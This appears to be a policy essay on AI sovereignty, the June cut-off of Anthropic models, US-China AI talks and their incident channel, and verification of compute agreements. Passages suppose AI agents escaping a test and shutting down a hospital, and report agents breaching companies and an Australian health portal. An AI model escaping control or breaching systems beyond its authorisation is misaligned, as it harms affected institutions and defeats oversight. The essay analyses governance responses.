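*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected responses from European politicians. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. The model, Fable 5, had been public for only three days, so probably no hospital depended on it yet. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, thought sovereignty now had more to do with "code than cannons" and blamed Britain's emphasis on safety for holding back its own AI. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's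 safeguards before the launch.

In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the order a "wake-up call" and said that countries relying on foreign technology could lose it at any moment. The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, telling reporters that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

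In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the order was not a "kill switch" against Europe, as some European politicians called it. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and Americans lost access too. Export law was the only tool officials could use immediately, and it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners whatever officials intend. He still criticises that distinction because it shut out a French cyberdefender but did nothing about an American criminal.

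Christakis is probably right that Europe wasn't the target, but the way access returned is less reassuring. American organisations got Mythos 5 back while foreign partners were still waiting. Canada's cyberdefence agency had been using Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown (Geist, 2026), so even a close military ally had no guarantee of priority. Whatever officials intended, one government took a model away from the whole world on evidence it hadn't published.

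### Distrust of Chinese AI

Governments that restrict Chinese AI usually worry more about what might happen to their data than about losing access. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the Czech government followed that July. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app after the company failed to satisfy the regulator about its handling of Italians' personal data. The United States has since used its procurement law against DeepSeek.

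Given China's intelligence law, these restrictions are reasonable for DeepSeek's online service, but American authorities can demand foreigners' data too. A Czech official might answer that the United States is an ally with independent courts, but a Brazilian official has less reason to treat American and Chinese services differently. Some Europeans are also becoming warier of American services. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Parliament has replaced Google's search engine with a French one over worries about personal data.

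Companies also restrict customers by nationality without a government telling them to. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving businesses that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries where it doesn't sell. The rule applies wherever the business operates, so a software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company would lose access to Claude even if all its staff and customers were Singaporean.

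Anthropic's rule is better justified than the June order, because a Chinese parent company can be legally obliged to pass on what its subsidiary learns, while most foreigners have no such obligation to an adversary. But the rule is still crude, since it applies regardless of what the subsidiary does. It also means a third country could lose some of its access to American AI by accepting Chinese investment.

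A country that has downloaded one of China's open-weight models can keep using it whatever Beijing, Washington or the developer decides. It can also test the model more thoroughly than a closed American one, though not well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

### Four ways to depend less

European politicians mostly responded to the June order by calling for sovereign AI, which means AI that a country can run and control without another country's permission. Building it is one of four options, and they differ a good deal in what they cost and what they protect against:

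| Response | Cost | Capability lost | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train sovereign models | Very high | Large, at least for some years | Cut-offs and foreign control of training, though chips may still come from abroad |
| Run open-weight models | Moderate: computers and skilled staff | Some, because they trail the best closed models | Cut-offs and sending data abroad, but not flaws in the model |
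| Use several suppliers | Low: extra contracts and testing | Little, unless the best supplier drops out | Losing one company's model, but not a ban covering all of them |
| Negotiate guarantees | Concessions or threats | None while the promise holds | Sudden cut-offs, if the other government keeps its word |

The EU would struggle to train sovereign models that match American ones. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate Nolan attributes to the research firm Epoch AI. Days before the June order, the European Commission announced a plan for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. The Commission hasn't confirmed where its money will come from. Its plan would require only about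 10 per cent of cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the plan "very feeble".

European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to compete in advanced AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't believe Europe can compete with models like Fable 5 however much it invests. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, says that Mistral, France's leading developer, has "fallen far behind", and that Europe also lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

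Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questions whether Europe needs to catch up. She argues that if smaller models are only a few percentage points worse, closing the gap may not be worth the cost. That is convincing for summarising letters or answering routine questions from the public, but less so for cyberdefence, where a few points could decide whether the defender or the attacker finds a vulnerability first. A country could sensibly build smaller models for ordinary government work and buy the best ones for its security agencies.

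Open-weight models are a cheaper way to get most of the protection. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months, which many users could accept. Cohere, a Canadian company, used the June order to promote models that customers can run themselves, according to The Logic's *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives*. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, a country that relies on open models would keep the ones it has but could fall steadily behind.

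Carney recommended using several suppliers, which would have worked well in June. The order covered two models from one company, so customers could switch to OpenAI, Google or even an older version of Claude. Having several suppliers would work badly against an order covering every American developer, unless at least one supplier was from another country. Switching also takes preparation. Some tools move automatically to the newest model, so a business can depend on a model it didn't choose. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, therefore advises companies to find out which models their software uses.

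Röttger would rather secure access to American models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Geist wants a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones or, failing that, priority over other allies. Every ally could ask for equal treatment, but they can't all have priority over each other.

A contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped other countries in June, because the company had to obey the US government. They need a promise from the US government itself and some way to make it keep that promise. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them. But doing so would eventually hurt every country that uses the chips, which makes the threat hard to believe.

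The United States has its own reasons to be a reliable supplier. It wants allies to build on American AI rather than Chinese AI, and it leads the Pax Silica alliance, whose members include Japan, Britain and India, to secure supplies of chips. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that cutting off access might give Washington more leverage in the short term but could drive allies away later. This interest in keeping allies is Hardin's encapsulated interest applied to states. It may help explain why the controls lasted only 18 days, though it didn't stop the government from imposing them.

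### A hospital's choice

Suppose a European hospital system uses AI to read referral letters and pick out patients who need urgent treatment. It receives 10,000 urgent referrals a year. An American service catches 95 per cent of them, and an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers catches 92 per cent. Staff working without AI catch 80 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

With no interruptions, the American service misses 500 urgent patients a year and the hospital's own model misses 800. If Washington cut off the service for 18 days every year, the length of the June controls, about 493 urgent referrals would arrive in that time, and the staff would miss about 74 more of them than the service would have. The total would rise to 574, still well below 800. The weaker model would be the better choice only if the American service were unavailable for more than 73 days a year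 on average.

The break-even point depends heavily on how well the hospital copes without AI. It falls from 73 days to about 24 if the hospital has let experienced staff go and the remaining staff catch only half of the urgent cases. The Decoder quotes Geiping making a similar point about whole economies, saying that a shutdown could badly damage them once their ordinary work no longer functions without strong AI.

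The hospital could also buy the American service and keep the open-weight model as a backup. An 18-day cut-off would then lead to about 15 extra missed patients instead of 74. The hospital would have to pay for both systems and test the backup often enough to be sure it still worked. It would also still send patients' records to an American company whenever the main service was running. A psychiatric clinic might care more about keeping those records in its own country than about a three-point difference in accuracy.

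Each hospital in a country may be right to choose the American service, but if they all do, Washington could extract concessions from their government in a trade dispute just by threatening to cut off the service. No single hospital has much reason to consider that risk, so a government that wants its hospitals to keep backups will probably have to pay for them.

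## How does distrust decide who is invited to AI talks?

A country that buys its AI from abroad can still try to influence the rules that developers follow, but its officials have to be invited to the talks where other governments discuss those rules. The hardest decision has been whether to invite China. Some governments want to keep China out of AI talks because they don't trust it, while others distrust it just as much and think it has to be there for that reason.

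### Britain invites China

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work on the technology with its allies. The timing was awkward for Sunak, because newspapers had reported in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. (Prosecutors dropped the case two years later.)

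Sunak's reply could be right even if China was untrustworthy and Truss was right about Beijing's aims. In a speech the week before the summit, he said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage the leading AI powers. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain couldn't protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading countries.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the risks, but they accepted no limits on what they could build.

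On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the leading Western AI companies and agreed that governments should help test models before and after release. China was not part of that agreement. British ministers had warned beforehand that like-minded countries would hold some sessions without China.

This was a sensible compromise. Officials can discuss whether AI might be catastrophic without revealing secrets, but it is much harder to discuss how to test a particular model without doing so. China did get a platform, which Wu used to argue that countries of any size have an equal right to develop AI. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had no delegation.

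### Membership after Bletchley

Later hosts and organisers made quite different choices:

| Forum | Who is in | Who is out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States | China and most other countries | To pool technical work on testing; no public reason for leaving China out |
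| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | To give developing countries a larger voice |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | 40 experts, no more than two of any nationality | Government representatives and UN staff | Independent advice |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and other groups taking part | Taiwan, which has no UN seat | Every country should have a say |
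| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in 2025 | Any country that wants to join | Nobody, on paper | AI shouldn't be an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies |

Distrust is a more plausible explanation for China's absence from the network than China's lack of a government safety institute when the network formed, though the founders didn't give distrust as a reason. Kenya became a founding member without an institute like Britain's, and Chinese research bodies set up an association in 2025 to act as China's counterpart.

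In December 2025 the network's members dropped the word "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already renamed their own institutes, as Chesterman notes, and the 2025 summit in Paris had become an "AI Action" summit that many attendees thought was more like a trade show.

In Paris, China signed the closing statement, while Britain and the United States refused to. Less than a year and a half earlier, British politicians had argued over whether to let China into AI talks. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little about national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

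The UN panel faced a different kind of distrust, as the US government objected to the UN having such a role at all. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Americans still serve on the panel because members sit as individuals. The same US government now holds AI talks with China, the rival it says it must beat, so distrust alone doesn't explain who gets invited. China's ability to do harm gives Washington a reason to talk to it, and the UN has no comparable ability.

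China's proposed organisation, which it wants to base in Shanghai, would be open to everybody. Open membership doesn't make it neutral, because a host that pays for the staff and shapes the agenda can have a great deal of influence. Critics of the United States have long said this about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which are based in Washington.

### The September agreement

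Under President Biden, American and Chinese officials held only one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to try again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place that September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, chaired the session.

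One advantage of this arrangement is that trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention. But it also puts AI accidents on the same agenda as tariffs and chips, so a government angry about chip controls could cancel the talks on accidents in protest.

After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced two results: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also claims that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI.

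The Chinese wording is close to the American one in substance. Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) includes a summary in which the two countries set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a "China-US AI dialogue" on risks and benefits. The summary uses "artificial intelligence" throughout rather than "super intelligence", but this may not matter, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It could matter if an official had to decide whether a break-in by a fairly ordinary AI agent was serious enough to report.

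Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Chinese officials called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

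### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would go well beyond a hotline, and it is close to Abiri's recommendation in Caixin that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent added that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

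Three days later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more dialogue on AI and objected to treating too many things as security matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department did what he had objected to by restricting China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. In the Los Angeles Times article *‘Making history’* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that seeking cooperation while restricting supplies "doesn't set up the conditions for productive dialogue". Trump acknowledged that the rule might insult Xi.

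The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations on its own. In the same interview, he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

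The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks what human involvement would mean in practice. A commander might have to confirm every strike, or only approve the whole operation and let the AI choose the targets.

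Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards were a good thing but that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. So Bessent may have described a shared attitude as though it were an agreement. What Bessent described still goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it also covers other military operations. But the nuclear agreement was easier to interpret, since what counts as using a nuclear weapon is much less doubtful.

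UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a short Taiwanese news report, said the next round of the formal dialogue would be on the 27th of that month and that officials were still settling the agenda and participants. There is no clear public record that the round took place or of what it produced. The Shenzhen summit therefore can't be treated as a substitute for that round, and the exchange of testing practices is so far only planned.

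### When an accident looks like an attack

The incident channel is the most promising part of the agreement, although the two governments have barely started designing it. The American broadcaster VOA asked several specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

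AI companies and security researchers were working through tens of thousands of incidents in September, so Triolo's threshold might overwhelm officials with reports of trivial break-ins. Chan's threshold would produce far fewer reports, but some might arrive after the damage was done.

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and shut down the computers at a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers and could easily conclude that US intelligence was responsible. If the two governments have a working channel, an American official can call within the hour, explain that a test has gone wrong and list the servers the agents are using.

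China may doubt the explanation, since a real attacker might say the same thing. But the list helps Chinese engineers block the agents even if they doubt it, and a real attacker would be reluctant to hand the list over. The call is useful between governments that don't trust each other, and probably more useful than between allies, who are less likely to suspect an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

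However, Washington and Beijing can only use a channel to warn each other about incidents they know of. Triolo says both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general reporting requirement, and Jay Clayton's task force was only considering one in the autumn. Google took four months to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies.

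### Why invite a state you distrust?

China can build dangerous AI whether or not it is invited to talks. If the leading democracies agreed among themselves to limit the training of the most capable models, the Chinese company DeepSeek could continue training its own. Excluding China would even give it a better excuse to ignore the limits, because it would have had no part in writing them.

This argument is less decisive than it may seem. A group of countries that controls advanced chips can restrict what China builds even if China doesn't agree, as the US government has been trying to do. But withholding chips can't get China to report an accident or test its own models for dangerous abilities.

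Talks also give each government information about the other. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good selfish reason for Americans to attend, and Chinese officials have the same one. Each side hears only what the other chooses to say, but even a vague or evasive answer may show which risks worry the other government.

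The people who favour talks don't expect much from them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic aim is for the countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

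### Why leave it out?

The best reason to exclude a distrusted state is that safety work can involve dangerous knowledge. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators have to know which steps are difficult, and a list of those steps would be useful to a weapons programme. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment also describes a security flaw. Triolo thinks the incident channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

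Some safety knowledge is worth sharing even with a rival. If American researchers found a reliable way to detect that a model was hiding its reasoning, they would have good reason to tell their Chinese colleagues, since an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too. A model that is easier to control is also more useful to the Chinese army, but that military advantage looks small next to the risk of leaving a powerful system poorly controlled.

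Exclusion can also produce a more definite text. At Bletchley, 28 countries agreed that AI might be catastrophic, but only a smaller group, without China, agreed on anything about testing. When every member must consent, the group tends to settle on what the least willing member can accept. But the least willing member isn't always the distrusted one, as Britain and the United States showed in Paris. Kratsios and Trump have been at least as hostile to international rules as any Chinese official. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that Trump promised at the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders to block any "globalist" regulation of AI.

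The remaining objection is that an invitation makes a government look respectable. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin. The Los Angeles Times described the photographs, with Xi in the place of honour, as exactly the image Beijing had wanted. If a meeting produces only photographs, the host benefits without giving anything in return. This objection is much weaker against a working channel between technical staff, because hardly anyone would photograph it.

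### Different members for different jobs

These arguments conflict only if one forum has to do everything. The case for including China in an incident channel is strong, because a warning can't help a country under attack if it doesn't get there. Members also need to share very little beyond the warning itself.

Leaks are the main concern in detailed work on dangerous capabilities, so it makes sense to restrict membership to governments that can keep each other's secrets. The network of institutes fits this description fairly well. It could still publish its less sensitive methods for Chinese developers to use.

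It is less clear who should be invited to write standards. In his review of Matthijs Maas's work on AI governance, Chesterman describes the idea that small, like-minded groups might settle norms first and let others join later. He worries that this takes time the rest of the world might not have. The countries left out may also treat the result as a club's rules and write their own. A small group would do better to bring in outsiders before the text is final.

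A treaty limiting AI capabilities would have to include every country able to exceed the limit, and its members would need a way to check each other's compliance. Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would verify even their November understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Companies at the table

At Bletchley, China was absent from the discussion of testing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies took part. In July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He did so without being elected by any country, while most countries have to wait years for a seat on the council.

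Clark told the council that the world couldn't leave the development of AI solely to private companies. He was probably a good witness for that view. Governments also keep inviting people like him because the companies know how their models behave and make many of the decisions that governments would like to influence. The US government can't promise China much about American models unless the companies do what it says.

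The reasons for inviting China also apply to AI companies, which can build dangerous systems and have information that others need. The objections apply too. A company might use a summit to make voluntary promises look like regulation. Companies could also weaken the text of any agreement, and Chesterman says that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposals in practice.

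Companies are subject to governments in a way that China isn't. A government doesn't need OpenAI's consent to regulate it, so it doesn't have to give OpenAI a vote. Companies should attend the talks as witnesses and answer questions about their own incidents. Officials should then be able to ask them to leave before deciding what to require of them.

Companies could be given votes in AI talks, much as employers have votes in the International Labour Organization. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four can vote separately, so workers have as many votes as employers. But at AI summits, nobody has comparable standing to speak for the people whose jobs or safety depend on the companies' decisions.

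### Countries with no advanced AI

Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Australia belongs to the network of institutes but not to the US–China channel, so it wouldn't have received a warning through that channel. Many countries belong to neither, and an AI agent can also breach a hospital's computer systems in those countries.

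Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, made a similar complaint about Shenzhen, where the three leaders were expected to discuss his country's war without him. He said big countries think they can decide the future of the whole world, and called this "a huge mistake". A Chinese official told the Los Angeles Times that the Europeans would have been welcome, though nobody had formally invited them. Putin said afterwards that the three leaders broadly agreed that they need to watch for security threats from AI, so AI may be another subject they discuss without the countries they leave out.

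Some countries have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has the chip-machine maker ASML, but most countries have no comparable company. The Netherlands and China issued a joint statement supporting international rules on military AI and a role for the UN. Sada El-Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* quotes an economist in Beijing who thinks European countries don't want to be left out of discussions of AI governance.

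The practical objection to including everyone is that nearly 200 governments can't negotiate quickly. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed AI at its 2024 Summit of the Future, there was no interest in creating an ambitious new body and no money for one. The Global Dialogue lets all its members speak, but it can't make the United States or China do anything.

Countries without advanced AI could ask for a right to be warned, which is a more modest request than a seat in every negotiation. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had negotiated a convention that obliges its members to notify any state that a nuclear accident might physically affect, including states without reactors. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it. A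 similar convention for AI could oblige the United States and China to warn countries such as Australia and Kenya as well as each other, and neither would have to reveal more than it had already told its main rival.

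## Can inspection take the place of trust?

A warning about an AI accident can be useful even to a government that doubts the sender, but a promise to stop training a dangerous model is of little use to a rival that doesn't believe it. If the United States and China each made such a promise, each would want evidence that the other was keeping it. Verification means getting that evidence without relying on the other side's word.

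### Why two rivals might both race

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each side would hold back from building superintelligence if it were sure that the other would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The political scientist Andrew Kydd analyses such games in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where he defines trusting a rival as believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. How strongly does a state have to believe this before it should hold back?

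Each state might value the four possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

- Both hold back: R = 10.
- It races while the other holds back: T = 8.
- Both race: P = 4.
- It holds back while the other races: S = 0.

Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. On average, holding back is worth pR + (1 − p)S, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good as racing when

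p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With these numbers the threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67. A state that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back should therefore race, although it would prefer that neither did, and its rival may be reasoning the same way.

If inspectors have a 75 per cent chance of catching the other state when it races, holding back alone is worth 3 on average instead of 0, because the honest state starts racing too when they catch its rival, and then gets 4. This lowers the threshold to about 0.33. If inspectors are equally likely to catch the state's own racing, racing alone is worth 5 on average instead of 8, and the threshold falls to about 0.17. The state could then sensibly hold back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

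In this game, a state that wants both sides to hold back gains from being open to inspection, because its rival then has less to fear from holding back. Governments, however, tend to see accepting inspectors as a concession they make so that they can inspect others.

Inspection can also restrain a leader who would prefer to win alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 to him, more than the 10 he gets if both sides hold back. Without inspection, he should race whatever he expects his rival to do. If inspectors would catch him 75 per cent of the time, racing alone is worth only 6. If the same inspectors also watch his rival, he should hold back when there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the rival will hold back too.

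Whatever the payoffs, though, the threshold reaches zero only if inspectors catch every violation, so real inspection always leaves some need for trust. Inspectors also have to catch violations early. If they noticed so late that the honest state got only 2 and the cheat got 6, the threshold would rise again from 0.17 to about 0.42. Early detection matters a great deal for AI that helps build its own successors, because a few weeks' head start might be hard to recover from.

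A state can also make itself easier to trust by giving up something valuable. Kydd argues that Mikhail Gorbachev did this in the late 1980s, when he took steps to disengage from Europe that an expansionist leader would not have taken. No AI power has done anything comparable. The American companies' pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and a company that intended to race could easily have paused for that long.

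### Checking what a country declares

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives inspectors the tasks of checking that a country's declared data centres are doing what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, not small users.

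Researchers have proposed many methods. Most of the readiness ratings below come from Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 mechanisms:

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and counts | Missing or extra chips | Who has how much computing power, and where | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
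| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, tampering, chips that should be off | The site's layout and security | Ready now |
| Records of computation | Training that differs from what the developer declared | Possibly code, data and weights | Needs research |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Activity that doesn't match the declaration | Data passing between chips | Needs research and manufacturing |
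| Satellite images | Large data centres | Little that others can't already see | Ready now for large sites |
| Electricity data | Heavy, continuous power use | Other industrial activity | Ready now for rough checks |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff know, and who spoke | Ready now, but nobody knows how well it would work |

The simplest methods support each other. Inspectors could check the chips in a data centre against a register of unique identifiers. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors also compare the site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. A site that uses much more may contain undeclared chips.

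Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. A treaty would most need methods that do, but these are the least ready. In one proposal, a developer could save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data, and inspectors could then repeat a sample of the training to check that the results match. Another proposal is a chip that counts its own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

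Scher and several colleagues have drafted a treaty that addresses this gap. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if inspectors couldn't be sure that chips weren't doing prohibited training, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This would be reliable, but the chips could no longer run existing models that people find useful. The draft notes a precedent for permanent inspectors in the American meat industry, where producers can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

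Even perfect records wouldn't show whether a model was safe. Nuclear inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that inspectors have no comparable method for detecting harm from AI in advance. They might show that a developer had stayed within a limit on computing power, but the model could still be dangerous if the limit was too high.

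### Finding what a country hides

Inspectors' harder task is finding data centres that a country hasn't declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small such a site would have to be for inspectors to miss it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

A site with 10,000 AI chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, so satellites can usually find it. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around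 the clock.

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a state is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Barnett gives the same range for the number of chips that training a frontier model may require. Inspectors could therefore miss the kind of site they most need to find. But the lower figure depends on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

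Sales records reduce the number of chips unaccounted for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million, still enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each.

New chips are much easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the specialised memory they need. If governments started tracking chips at the factory, they would have to search only for those sold before then, but the number of those grows every year they wait.

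Waiting also makes smaller sites more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, which is close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he would therefore restrict some research too, though compliance with those restrictions would be much harder to check.

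Inspectors also need to arrive before training finishes. Developers copy a model's weights many times during training, and the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A handful of chips can run the trained model. Barnett describes verifying the deletion of every copy as an unsolved problem.

Verification can still work, because a cheat has to avoid every method at once. Three independent methods that each catch a violation half the time would together catch it 87.5 per cent of the time, which would lower the threshold in the earlier example to about 0.08. But the methods might not be fully independent, since a state that is good at hiding a site from satellites may also be good at keeping its staff quiet.

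Whistleblowers could be especially useful because a secret project would need talented researchers, who are scarce. They would probably be more useful in the United States than in China, where someone who exposed a state project would have very little protection. American cheating would therefore be easier to detect, so whistleblowing would reassure Beijing more than Washington. An agreement that both sides could accept would need other ways to detect Chinese cheating.

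### Would states let inspectors in?

Barnett doubts that the major powers would accept intrusive inspections today, especially of military sites. But in the START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. Barnett thinks leaders might accept similar monitoring of AI if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race.

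An AI inspection could give away more than a count of nuclear missiles, because an inspector with access to a model's weights might copy them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using trusted equipment to analyse the sensitive data and keep it away from human inspectors.

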